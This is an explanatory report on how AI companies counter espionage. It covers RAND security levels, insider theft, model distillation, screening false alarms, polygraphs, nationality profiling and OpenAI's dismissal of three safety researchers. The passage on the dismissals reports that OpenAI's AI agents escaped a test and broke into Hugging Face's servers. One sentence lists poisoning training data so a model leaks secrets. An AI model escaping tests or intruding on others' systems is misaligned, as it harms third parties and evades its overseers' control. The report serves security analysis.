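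Some people join the CIA for reasons other than money, however. In the record class of the early 2000s, one recruit took a pay cut of nearly $100,000, and 70% had never worked for the government or the military. Some people are attracted to the CIA because it offers work that is illegal almost anywhere else. Ellis claims the agency is meeting its hiring goals, which suggests that AI salaries have not yet caused a general shortage of recruits, though it may still struggle to find enough programmers or Chinese speakers.

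The effect on experienced staff is much less clear, because the CIA does not publish how many operations officers resign each year or where they go. The three AI companies made only 71 counterintelligence hires in 2026. If a quarter came from the CIA, which is probably an overestimate, the agency would have lost about 18 people to them. One class of trainees could fill that many positions, but a trainee cannot quickly replace an officer who has spent 15 years learning how Chinese intelligence works.

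Some former officers may not have chosen to leave, since the agencies had been cutting staff before recruitment picked up. Hiring officers the government has already let go does it no further harm and keeps their experience in use against foreign spies. Intelligence Online also reports that recruiters now put great weight on applicants' political alignment, which could push some good candidates towards companies regardless of pay. Exit figures that separated resignations from job cuts, and included officers' years of service and next employers, would show whether AI companies are drawing experienced officers away from the CIA.

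## Which kinds of theft these teams can prevent

Former intelligence officers are most useful to an AI company when a theft depends on people, such as an engineer under pressure or a stranger who befriends one. They add less when hackers break in from abroad, and very little when a competitor tries to copy the company's model by asking its chatbot millions of questions.

### The cases compared

| Incident and status | Who had access | Target | How someone noticed | Time until then | Could a specialist have acted earlier? |
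|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google: jury convicted him of theft; he is appealing | Engineer with permission to read the files | Chip and data-centre designs | Google spotted an upload from China | About 18 months after the first upload | Yes, by searching his network history |
| Alfozan at OpenAI: charged with interception; denies it | Engineer with no authority to attend meetings in the room | Allegedly executives' conversations; purpose unclear | Staff found a recorder | About two days, or weeks if he made the earlier recordings | Perhaps, from his alleged questions about meeting rooms |
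| Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive: suspicion, no public charges | The chief executive | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | A specialist could have warned him but not overruled him |
| D'iu and Palantir: charged as a foreign agent; denies it | Outsider | Allegedly staff addresses and laptop screens | An employee saw a car following her | Unclear | Perhaps, from earlier footage of the car |
| Woman at a gym and a Google engineer: Google's suspicion | Outsider | Unclear | The engineer reported her | Unclear | Little need, since he apparently disclosed nothing |
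| OpenAI's staff forum, 2023: reported break-in | Outside hacker | Details of the technology's design | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not |

Google, OpenAI and Palantir all had records of suspicious behaviour before anyone acted on them. A specialist might have connected those records with a reason to worry about a particular person, but that connection is much easier to make in hindsight. Nobody at Palantir, for example, had a reason to look for one rented car among all those that passed its office.

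### RAND's five security levels

How much protection a company needs depends on who is trying to steal its secrets. Constantin reports that the chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, said Big Tech is a target "in the same way" as countries.

In 2024 some AI companies seemed badly prepared for such attackers. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers in coordination with the State Department. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers were taking their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. His team called some assessments of security "totally untethered to reality". To protect its sources, Gladstone did not say which company had which problem, so outsiders could not check its findings. Google DeepMind replied that it took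 security seriously.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, sets out five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. Each level includes the measures of those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the levels to training methods and other know-how.

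| Level | Attacker the company can probably stop | Examples of added measures for protecting know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Security training; sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a malicious employee | An insider-risk programme, formal limits on who knows what, and blocks on copying |
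| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's help | Travel rules and mandatory reporting of relationships |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, $1 billion and a state's help | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting and no remote work |

RAND is more cautious about level 5, which it says could only "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

The investigator jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic fit level 3, which includes the same software for spotting unusual behaviour and stopping files from leaving. Level 3 is not meant to withstand a state, and RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. A state can also recruit an employee, combining insider access with its own money and expertise. A company would therefore need more than investigators to resist a foreign intelligence service.

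It is unclear which level the leading companies have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says companies do not state their level publicly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the measures for levels 1 and 2, but do not grade any company. Level 5 still seems some way off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, was only a first version, and according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview from the same month, a task force was still developing prototypes.

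### Thefts that depend on people

The 2024 RAND study identified 38 ways to steal model weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The 2026 study lists 44 ways to obtain know-how. Five of the six additions involve watching, overhearing or talking to people, and intelligence officers have experience with all five. The sixth is planting training data that later makes a company's own model leak secrets.

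Encryption does not stop an employee from copying files he is allowed to open, because his computer decrypts them. Access limits reduce what he can open, and logs record what he does. Ding avoided Google's monitoring by pasting text into new documents. RAND's level 3 includes controls on copying and pasting, and level 4 includes software that marks sensitive data and tracks it from file to file. Engineers can install both without a former intelligence officer's help.

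An experienced investigator becomes more useful after an alert, when someone has to decide whether to question the employee and what to ask. Google's investigator got a signed statement from Ding that the company could have contradicted using its own logs. A former officer may also know how to set a canary trap, giving each suspect a slightly different version of a document to see which one leaks. The trap works well against someone who talks to journalists, but a foreign service would probably keep the document to itself.

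Digital controls do little against a hidden microphone, which records what people say before anyone types or encrypts it. Former officers know how spies get such devices into a building. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the US embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American intelligence did not find it until 1952.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how much physical security is worth paying for. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted the need for measures such as soundproofed rooms, while most from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential against states. Each group may be overrating the threats it knows best. Regular checks behind the television would have been enough to find the recorder at OpenAI.

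Former officers probably add most when a foreign service pressures staff. The service may create its own blackmail material, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe. Someone persuades an engineer to break a minor rule, then tells him it was a serious offence and threatens to report him unless he keeps helping. These conversations may take place away from company computers, so no log would record them. An engineer who has learned from a former operations officer how this tactic works is more likely to report his first mistake.

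Identity checks can catch applicants who use false identities, but not someone who applies under his own name after years of training by a foreign service. RAND considers such people hard to detect even at level 4, and considers government-style vetting an imperfect defence. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent with a security clearance, spied for Moscow on and off for two decades. Former officers may notice something odd in an applicant's history, but limiting each employee to one area of research reduces the damage more reliably.

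### Suppliers and remote intrusion

OpenAI's senior investigator is also expected to review hardware, software and suppliers, according to Huxiu. A former intelligence officer could help find out who really owns a supplier, or whether a proposed research partnership is a front for a foreign service. Even a security supplier can create a weakness, as happened in March 2021, when attackers gained access to video from some customers of Verkada, the camera company where Michael Evanoff is now chief security officer.

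Stopping attacks through software is mostly a job for engineers. RAND's experts rated these attacks feasible even for weak attackers, because AI developers rely heavily on code that anyone can contribute to. In December 2022, hackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, with one that stole data from the computers that installed it. Companies can reduce this risk by checking outside code before using it and not installing new versions automatically.

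Ordinary security also matters most against remote intruders. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit stolen logins and badly configured systems, so a company should fix these weaknesses before paying $400,000 for someone who can recognise a Russian hacking group. Keeping weights only on guarded servers, which RAND recommends from level 2, removes the risk that someone will steal them from a laptop. Former NSA staff may know how states break into networks and what to look for afterwards, while a former CIA officer who recruited human sources would add much less.

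### Distillation through ordinary access

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer can ask Claude difficult questions and train a competing model on the answers. Staff vetting does very little to prevent this because no employee has to help. The developer gets the answers as any customer would, without access to the weights or internal documents.

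On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from the models since late 2024.

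The companies allegedly used groups of accounts with similar payment details and bought access through resellers that hide where requests come from. The agencies said that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. They also accused DeepSeek of getting models to write out reasoning that the models' developers normally hide. That reasoning is valuable because it can teach another model how to solve a problem, as well as the answer.

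These are official accusations, not court findings. The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than saying the government directed them.

The agencies recommended that companies detect unusual use, share information with each other, and quietly make their answers to suspected distillers less useful. One warning sign is a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit. Making answers less useful could also affect honest customers without their knowledge. Much of this work resembles catching payment fraud. Threat-intelligence staff can help by tracing resellers and linking accounts to one buyer, but experience of recruiting spies is hardly relevant.

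Small-scale distillation is harder to spot. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used them to build 10,750 training examples, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A busy but ordinary customer could easily ask that many questions.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when they met US officials in Chengdu in July. A US official said the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. The same month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman called the September accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

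The Chinese officials are right that distillation is legal and common. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* also notes that American developers are in an awkward position to complain, because they face lawsuits from authors and artists over their own training data. But if the allegations are true, this defence does not justify the use of fraudulent accounts or disguised locations. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, so such a campaign could break their terms even if no court considered it theft.

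Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, distillation may be harming American companies more than any other kind of theft, even though it is the kind counterintelligence staff can do least about.

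### Why success is hard to measure

There is little public evidence that insider-risk programmes reduce AI companies' losses. RAND's levels are based on expert judgement, not on a comparison of thefts at companies with and without particular measures. At the workshop for the 2026 study, twenty experts rated how feasible each kind of attack was and how well companies could defend against it. Their ratings are a sensible guide to where a company is weak, but nobody can tell from them how many thefts a measure would prevent.

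Prevented and undetected thefts both leave no record. If a company hires ten investigators and finds no thefts the following year, the investigators may have deterred every spy or missed them all. If it finds more thefts than before, the investigators may be catching a larger share of them.

During Gladstone's interviews, its technology chief, Edouard Harris, heard of a security official at an AI company who was not worried about Chinese theft because no model resembling the company's work had appeared in China. But a foreign service has no reason to publish what it steals, and a stolen training method could improve a Chinese model without leaving any obvious sign. Harris said American AI work was being stolen "on a routine basis", but the few publicly known cases are not enough to support that claim.

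Staged thefts would provide better evidence. A company could ask a trusted employee to copy marked files or hide a harmless recorder in a meeting room, then measure how often and how quickly its investigators notice. In a 2016 experiment that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers at 46 companies tried to get sensitive information only by looking around, and succeeded in 91% of attempts. A company could also introduce a new control in half its teams and compare the results of staged thefts in both halves. The results would not show how many real spies the control had deterred, and they might make security look better than it is, since few testers are as patient or skilled as a professional intelligence officer.

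## How accurate and fair employee screening is

Staged thefts can measure how many spies a security team misses, but not how many innocent people it suspects. At a company with 5,000 employees, two of whom are spies, a check that catches 95% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 52 people. About 50 of them would be innocent.

### Why most alarms are false

Most of the flagged people are innocent because spies are so rare. If a company has 5,000 employees and two are spies, a check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people produces about 50 false alarms. A flagged employee has about a 1 in 27 chance of being a spy. That is far higher than the 1 in 2,500 chance before the check, so a flag is a good reason to look more closely but a poor reason to accuse anyone. If 200 of the employees were spies, about 80% of the people flagged by the same check would be guilty.

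A second check with the same error rates helps a great deal, provided its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| | Spies | Innocent employees | Chance that someone in this row is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 2 | 4,998 | 0.04% |
| Flagged by the first check | 1.9 | 50 | 4% |
| Flagged by both checks | 1.8 | 0.5 | 78% |

The price is that the chance of catching both spies falls from about 90% to 81%.

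It is hard to make the second check independent of the first. Suppose the first check flags employees who often contact people abroad, and the interviewer who does the second check also finds foreign contacts suspicious. If the interviewer wrongly suspects half of the innocent people flagged by the first check, 25 innocent people are flagged twice, and only about 7% of everyone flagged twice are spies. A better second check would be to ask a manager whether the employee's project required the files he copied, because that depends on different information.

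Repeating a check can also increase the number of innocent employees it flags. If software wrongly flags a new random 1% of 5,000 innocent employees each month, it will flag about 570 of them at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as an engineer who likes working at night, so fewer than 570 people would be flagged.

AI companies do not publish error rates for their employee screening, and nobody knows how many spies they employ. Behaviour monitoring also has a weakness, which Athow and Hale (2026) describe in *‘A candidate who was hostile from day one never produces that baseline’*. If a spy starts stealing in his first week, the software has no innocent period to compare his behaviour with.

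### What polygraphs can and cannot do

Michael Evanoff of Verkada recommends lie-detector tests where necessary and wants companies to keep checking employees' finances after hiring them, according to Huxiu. His State Department experience is relevant, but Security Sales & Integration's *Former State Department Assistant Secretary Michael Evanoff Joins Verkada* (2025) reports that his job includes advising Verkada's customers on security, so he has some commercial interest in companies taking espionage seriously.

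A polygraph records signs of stress, such as heart rate, while someone answers questions, and the examiner infers from them whether the person is lying. But honest people can also be nervous, especially when their job depends on the result.

The most thorough assessment of polygraphs for security screening is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), by a committee of American scientists. It includes a worked example with 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies, and an assumed accuracy index of 0.90. This means the test would rate a random spy as more deceptive than a random loyal employee 90% of the time. The committee considered this better than real polygraphs are likely to achieve.

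| How the examiner sets the test | Spies who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| To avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the first setting, only one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the second, most of the spies pass, keep their jobs and can cite the result in their defense. At the company with 5,000 employees and two spies, the first setting would fail about 800 innocent people, while the second would fail about 20 and would probably miss both spies.

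A National Research Council committee found 57 polygraph studies good enough to use, but all of them tested lies about a specific incident, usually a mock crime. It called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak". Screening questions are vaguer than a question such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", which has a clear answer. An honest researcher asked whether he has ever revealed confidential information may start worrying about a conversation at a conference.

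Spies can train to beat a polygraph, and a foreign intelligence service has the time and money to teach them. Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while selling CIA secrets to Moscow. Some evidence also suggests that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react as liars are expected to. A truthful Chinese engineer who knows that his employer is worried about Chinese spies might therefore be more likely to fail.

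The committee accepted that polygraphs may still deter some spies and lead others to confess, because people believe they work, but it warned that managers who share the belief may relax other security measures. It recommended that if agencies screen staff with polygraphs at all, a failed test should lead to further investigation, never directly to dismissal. Doctors use imperfect screening tests in a similar way, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with, and the committee found no such test for spies.

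The number of Energy Department employees covered by polygraph screening later fell from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Some people who have worked with the tests share the scientists' doubts. Brian O'Neill writes in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that his 27 years at the CIA have made him wary of how certain the results can seem.

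AI doesn't yet solve the problem. Critics quoted in Sternstein's *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026) argue that software meant to detect lies from voices or faces has no scientific backing and will add errors of its own.

Most American companies cannot legally follow Evanoff's advice. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally forbids private employers to require, request or suggest a lie-detector test, as the US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) explains. They also may not punish someone for refusing. The ban covers voice-stress analysers and similar devices, so it would probably cover software that judges an applicant's honesty from his voice.

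The law has a few exceptions. The federal government may test employees of contractors doing intelligence or counterintelligence work, and some security-guard and drug companies may test applicants. Any private employer investigating a specific economic loss may ask an employee to take a polygraph if he had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects him. The employer must explain its suspicion in writing beforehand, and the employee can refuse or stop at any time. Google could perhaps have asked Ding to take a test about the files he uploaded, but an AI company could not test all its researchers once a year.

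This last exception covers the situation in which polygraphs work best, because the questions concern one event and the people tested are much more likely to be guilty. If one of ten people with access to a room hid a recorder there, and the test had the error rates of the committee's more sensitive setting, someone who failed would have about a 36% chance of being guilty. That is far higher than one in 200, but still too low to justify dismissing anyone.

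### Nationality as a warning sign

A large share of AI researchers in the United States come from other countries. In a 2022 sample by the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. These figures suggest that well over half were foreign-born, though the sample is four years old and the place of a first degree is only a rough guide to birthplace.

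Suspecting everyone from China would therefore produce many false alarms. If the company with 5,000 employees had the same mix, 1,900 of them would have studied in China, and even if both spies were in that group, about 99.9% of it would be innocent. The company would also overlook spies from elsewhere. The Justice Department's recent suspects include a Saudi and a Russian, and a corporate competitor could recruit an American just as easily.

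A check can treat people unequally even if it doesn't use information about where they come from. Software that flags foreign calls, money transfers and trips will flag immigrants with parents abroad more often. Suppose it wrongly flags 50 people at a company where 38% of the staff studied in China, and those employees are twice as likely as their colleagues to be wrongly flagged. About 28 of the 50 would then be people who studied in China. A company can detect this by comparing how often the check wrongly flags each group, but it would have to keep sensitive data about its employees.

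Federal law limits how employers may use information from screening. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids them to treat workers differently because of their race or national origin. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids most employers to discriminate by citizenship when hiring or firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents, but not people on temporary work visas. Both laws allow some exceptions for national security, such as when a government contract requires citizens, but a general worry about Chinese spies doesn't qualify.

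Export rules do require companies to treat some foreign employees differently. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign employee, the law can treat this as an export to the employee's country, called a deemed export. A chip company may therefore need a government licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can see certain manufacturing methods. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or people granted asylum. It limits access to particular technology and is not a test of whether the engineer is trustworthy.

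Companies sometimes apply export-control rules too broadly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that the company had made permanent residents show foreign passports as part of its export checks. Companies are safer if they first decide whether a job involves controlled technology, and ask about nationality only if it does.

### The China Initiative

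The Justice Department's China Initiative shows what can go wrong when investigators concentrate on one country. The department launched it in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft, but many of its later cases concerned academics who had allegedly hidden Chinese jobs or funding.

In late 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Many of the rest were in China, where American prosecutors could not reach them, and other cases were still open, so the lack of a conviction does not mean that a court cleared the defendant.

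The Justice Department's China Initiative had some clear successes. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Ministry of State Security officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine technology, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years in prison. Its cases against academics went much worse. FBI agents had suspected Anming Hu, a professor at the University of Tennessee, of spying, but prosecutors charged him with hiding his ties to a Chinese university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. Four months later prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an MIT professor accused of hiding Chinese links from the Energy Department, after concluding that they could not prove it.

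Civil rights groups and many scientists said the department was profiling people of Chinese descent. The share of defendants with Chinese heritage is weak evidence of this on its own, since even a fair programme against Chinese spying would probably charge many people with ties to China. The failed cases are stronger evidence, because they suggest that prosecutors sometimes treated ordinary academic contacts as signs of wrongdoing.

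Matthew Olsen, head of the US Justice Department's national security division, ended the department's China Initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no bias in its decisions and that genuine security concerns had driven them. But he accepted that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful perception that the department held people with ties to China to a different standard.

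The department had also pointed out that about 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. That is a good reason to watch Chinese intelligence services closely, but it is almost no help in judging how likely a particular Chinese researcher is to be a spy, because nearly all Chinese researchers could be innocent even if every spy worked for China.

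Losing talent also harms security, because researchers who go back to China take years of experience with them, and Chinese laboratories can hire them without stealing anything. In a 2023 paper by the sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues, 61% of about 1,300 surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities said they felt pressure to leave the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

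### Finding leakers with the same tools

Software can record who opened a file, but not why. A spy, an employee talking to a journalist and a researcher collecting evidence of a safety problem might all copy internal documents and then use an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

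Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the three researchers of sharing model designs with an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed them eight days before Alfozan's arrest over the hidden recorder, not after it, as the article says. Staff had found the recorder only the day before the dismissals, so the leak inquiry probably began for other reasons.

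According to Huxiu, which relays foreign press reports, OpenAI's security team went through the researchers' private phones and found that they had used disappearing messages to chat with an outside safety researcher. The messages were gone, so the team could see whom the researchers had contacted but not what they had said. Spies use disappearing messages, but so do many people who value their privacy. It is unclear whether the researchers agreed to the search. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts and messages, except when they reasonably believe the material is relevant to a misconduct investigation.

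The researchers gave a different account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate after its AI agents escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni, who worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, had removed sensitive details from material before he shared it.

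Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a model safer, and a company may enforce that rule more strictly against someone it finds troublesome. To judge the dismissals, outsiders would need to see the rule, what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches.

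The researchers also warned that the dismissals may have a "chilling" effect on other employees, as Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. This could harm security as well as safety. An engineer who sees colleagues lose their jobs over conversations with outsiders may not report his own odd conversation with a stranger, even though counterintelligence teams want to hear about such conversations.

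### What California's whistleblower law protects

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers from the most advanced AI models. It covers staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it probably protects many safety researchers but not an engineer who happens to notice a problem.

The company may not punish an employee for reporting a concern if he has reasonable cause to believe either that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. A catastrophic risk broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above him, or a colleague with the power to investigate or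 fix the problem.

If an employee sues and shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. This demanding standard helps employees when a company claims that an unrelated security breach was the real reason.

SB 53 protects reports only to certain recipients, and journalists, outside researchers and groups such as METR are not among them. It would therefore probably not protect an employee who sent confidential information to METR on his own initiative, though it could protect him if the company actually dismissed him for an earlier report to his manager. Other laws may help. California protects employees in any job who report suspected violations of law to the government, and federal law lets people give trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report such violations.

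Large AI developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally and update them monthly on the investigation. The channel offers little anonymity if an insider-risk investigator can look up who opened the reporting page. A company could run the channel through an outside firm and keep its traffic out of the security logs.

### The case for intrusive checks

The strongest argument for intrusive checks is that a single theft could be extremely costly and impossible to reverse. A company cannot get back a training method once a competitor has learned it. If each of the two spies in the 5,000-person company has a 5% chance of stealing something worth $1 billion, the expected loss is $100 million. Investigating all 52 flagged employees at $20,000 each would cost about $1 million, so the check could be well worth it even though nearly all of its alarms are false.

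Checks can also protect employees. An employee may be relieved if the company learns early that they have large debts, or that a foreign government is threatening their relatives, and offers help. Limits on access alone would not protect that employee, because they would still know their own team's secrets.

This argument is convincing only if a false alarm does little harm. If the 50 innocent people never learn that an investigator spent an hour reading their logs, the harm to them is small. If they lose their projects or visas, the company has harmed 50 people to find two spies, and other employees will learn to hide things from it. The National Research Council's rule for polygraphs, that a failed test should lead only to further investigation, makes sense for any check with so many false alarms.

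A company can reduce the harm further by reserving the most intrusive checks for the few people with access to model weights or the most valuable research. Before acting against an employee, it could let them see and answer the evidence, and have someone outside the security team review the decision. This review matters most in leak inquiries into safety staff, because the company may have its own reasons to want them found guilty.

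*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter limits on access after the case. With such limits, a company doesn't have to guess who is a spy or accuse anyone, though they slow everyone down a little. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it uses access controls alongside vetting and monitoring, which seems sensible.

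Executives should face the same checks as their staff. In *A former FBI operative says the easiest way into a company*, Sataua (2026) reports that Peter Warmka, a former CIA officer who trains companies in counterintelligence, said many senior executives believe some security measures imposed on junior employees do not apply to them. Huxiu quotes a former head of security at ASML who said 90% of companies completely ignore the risk of someone infiltrating their leadership. That figure sounds more like an impression than a survey result. Still, a company that searches a researcher's phone but not its chief executive's is exempting the person who knows more.
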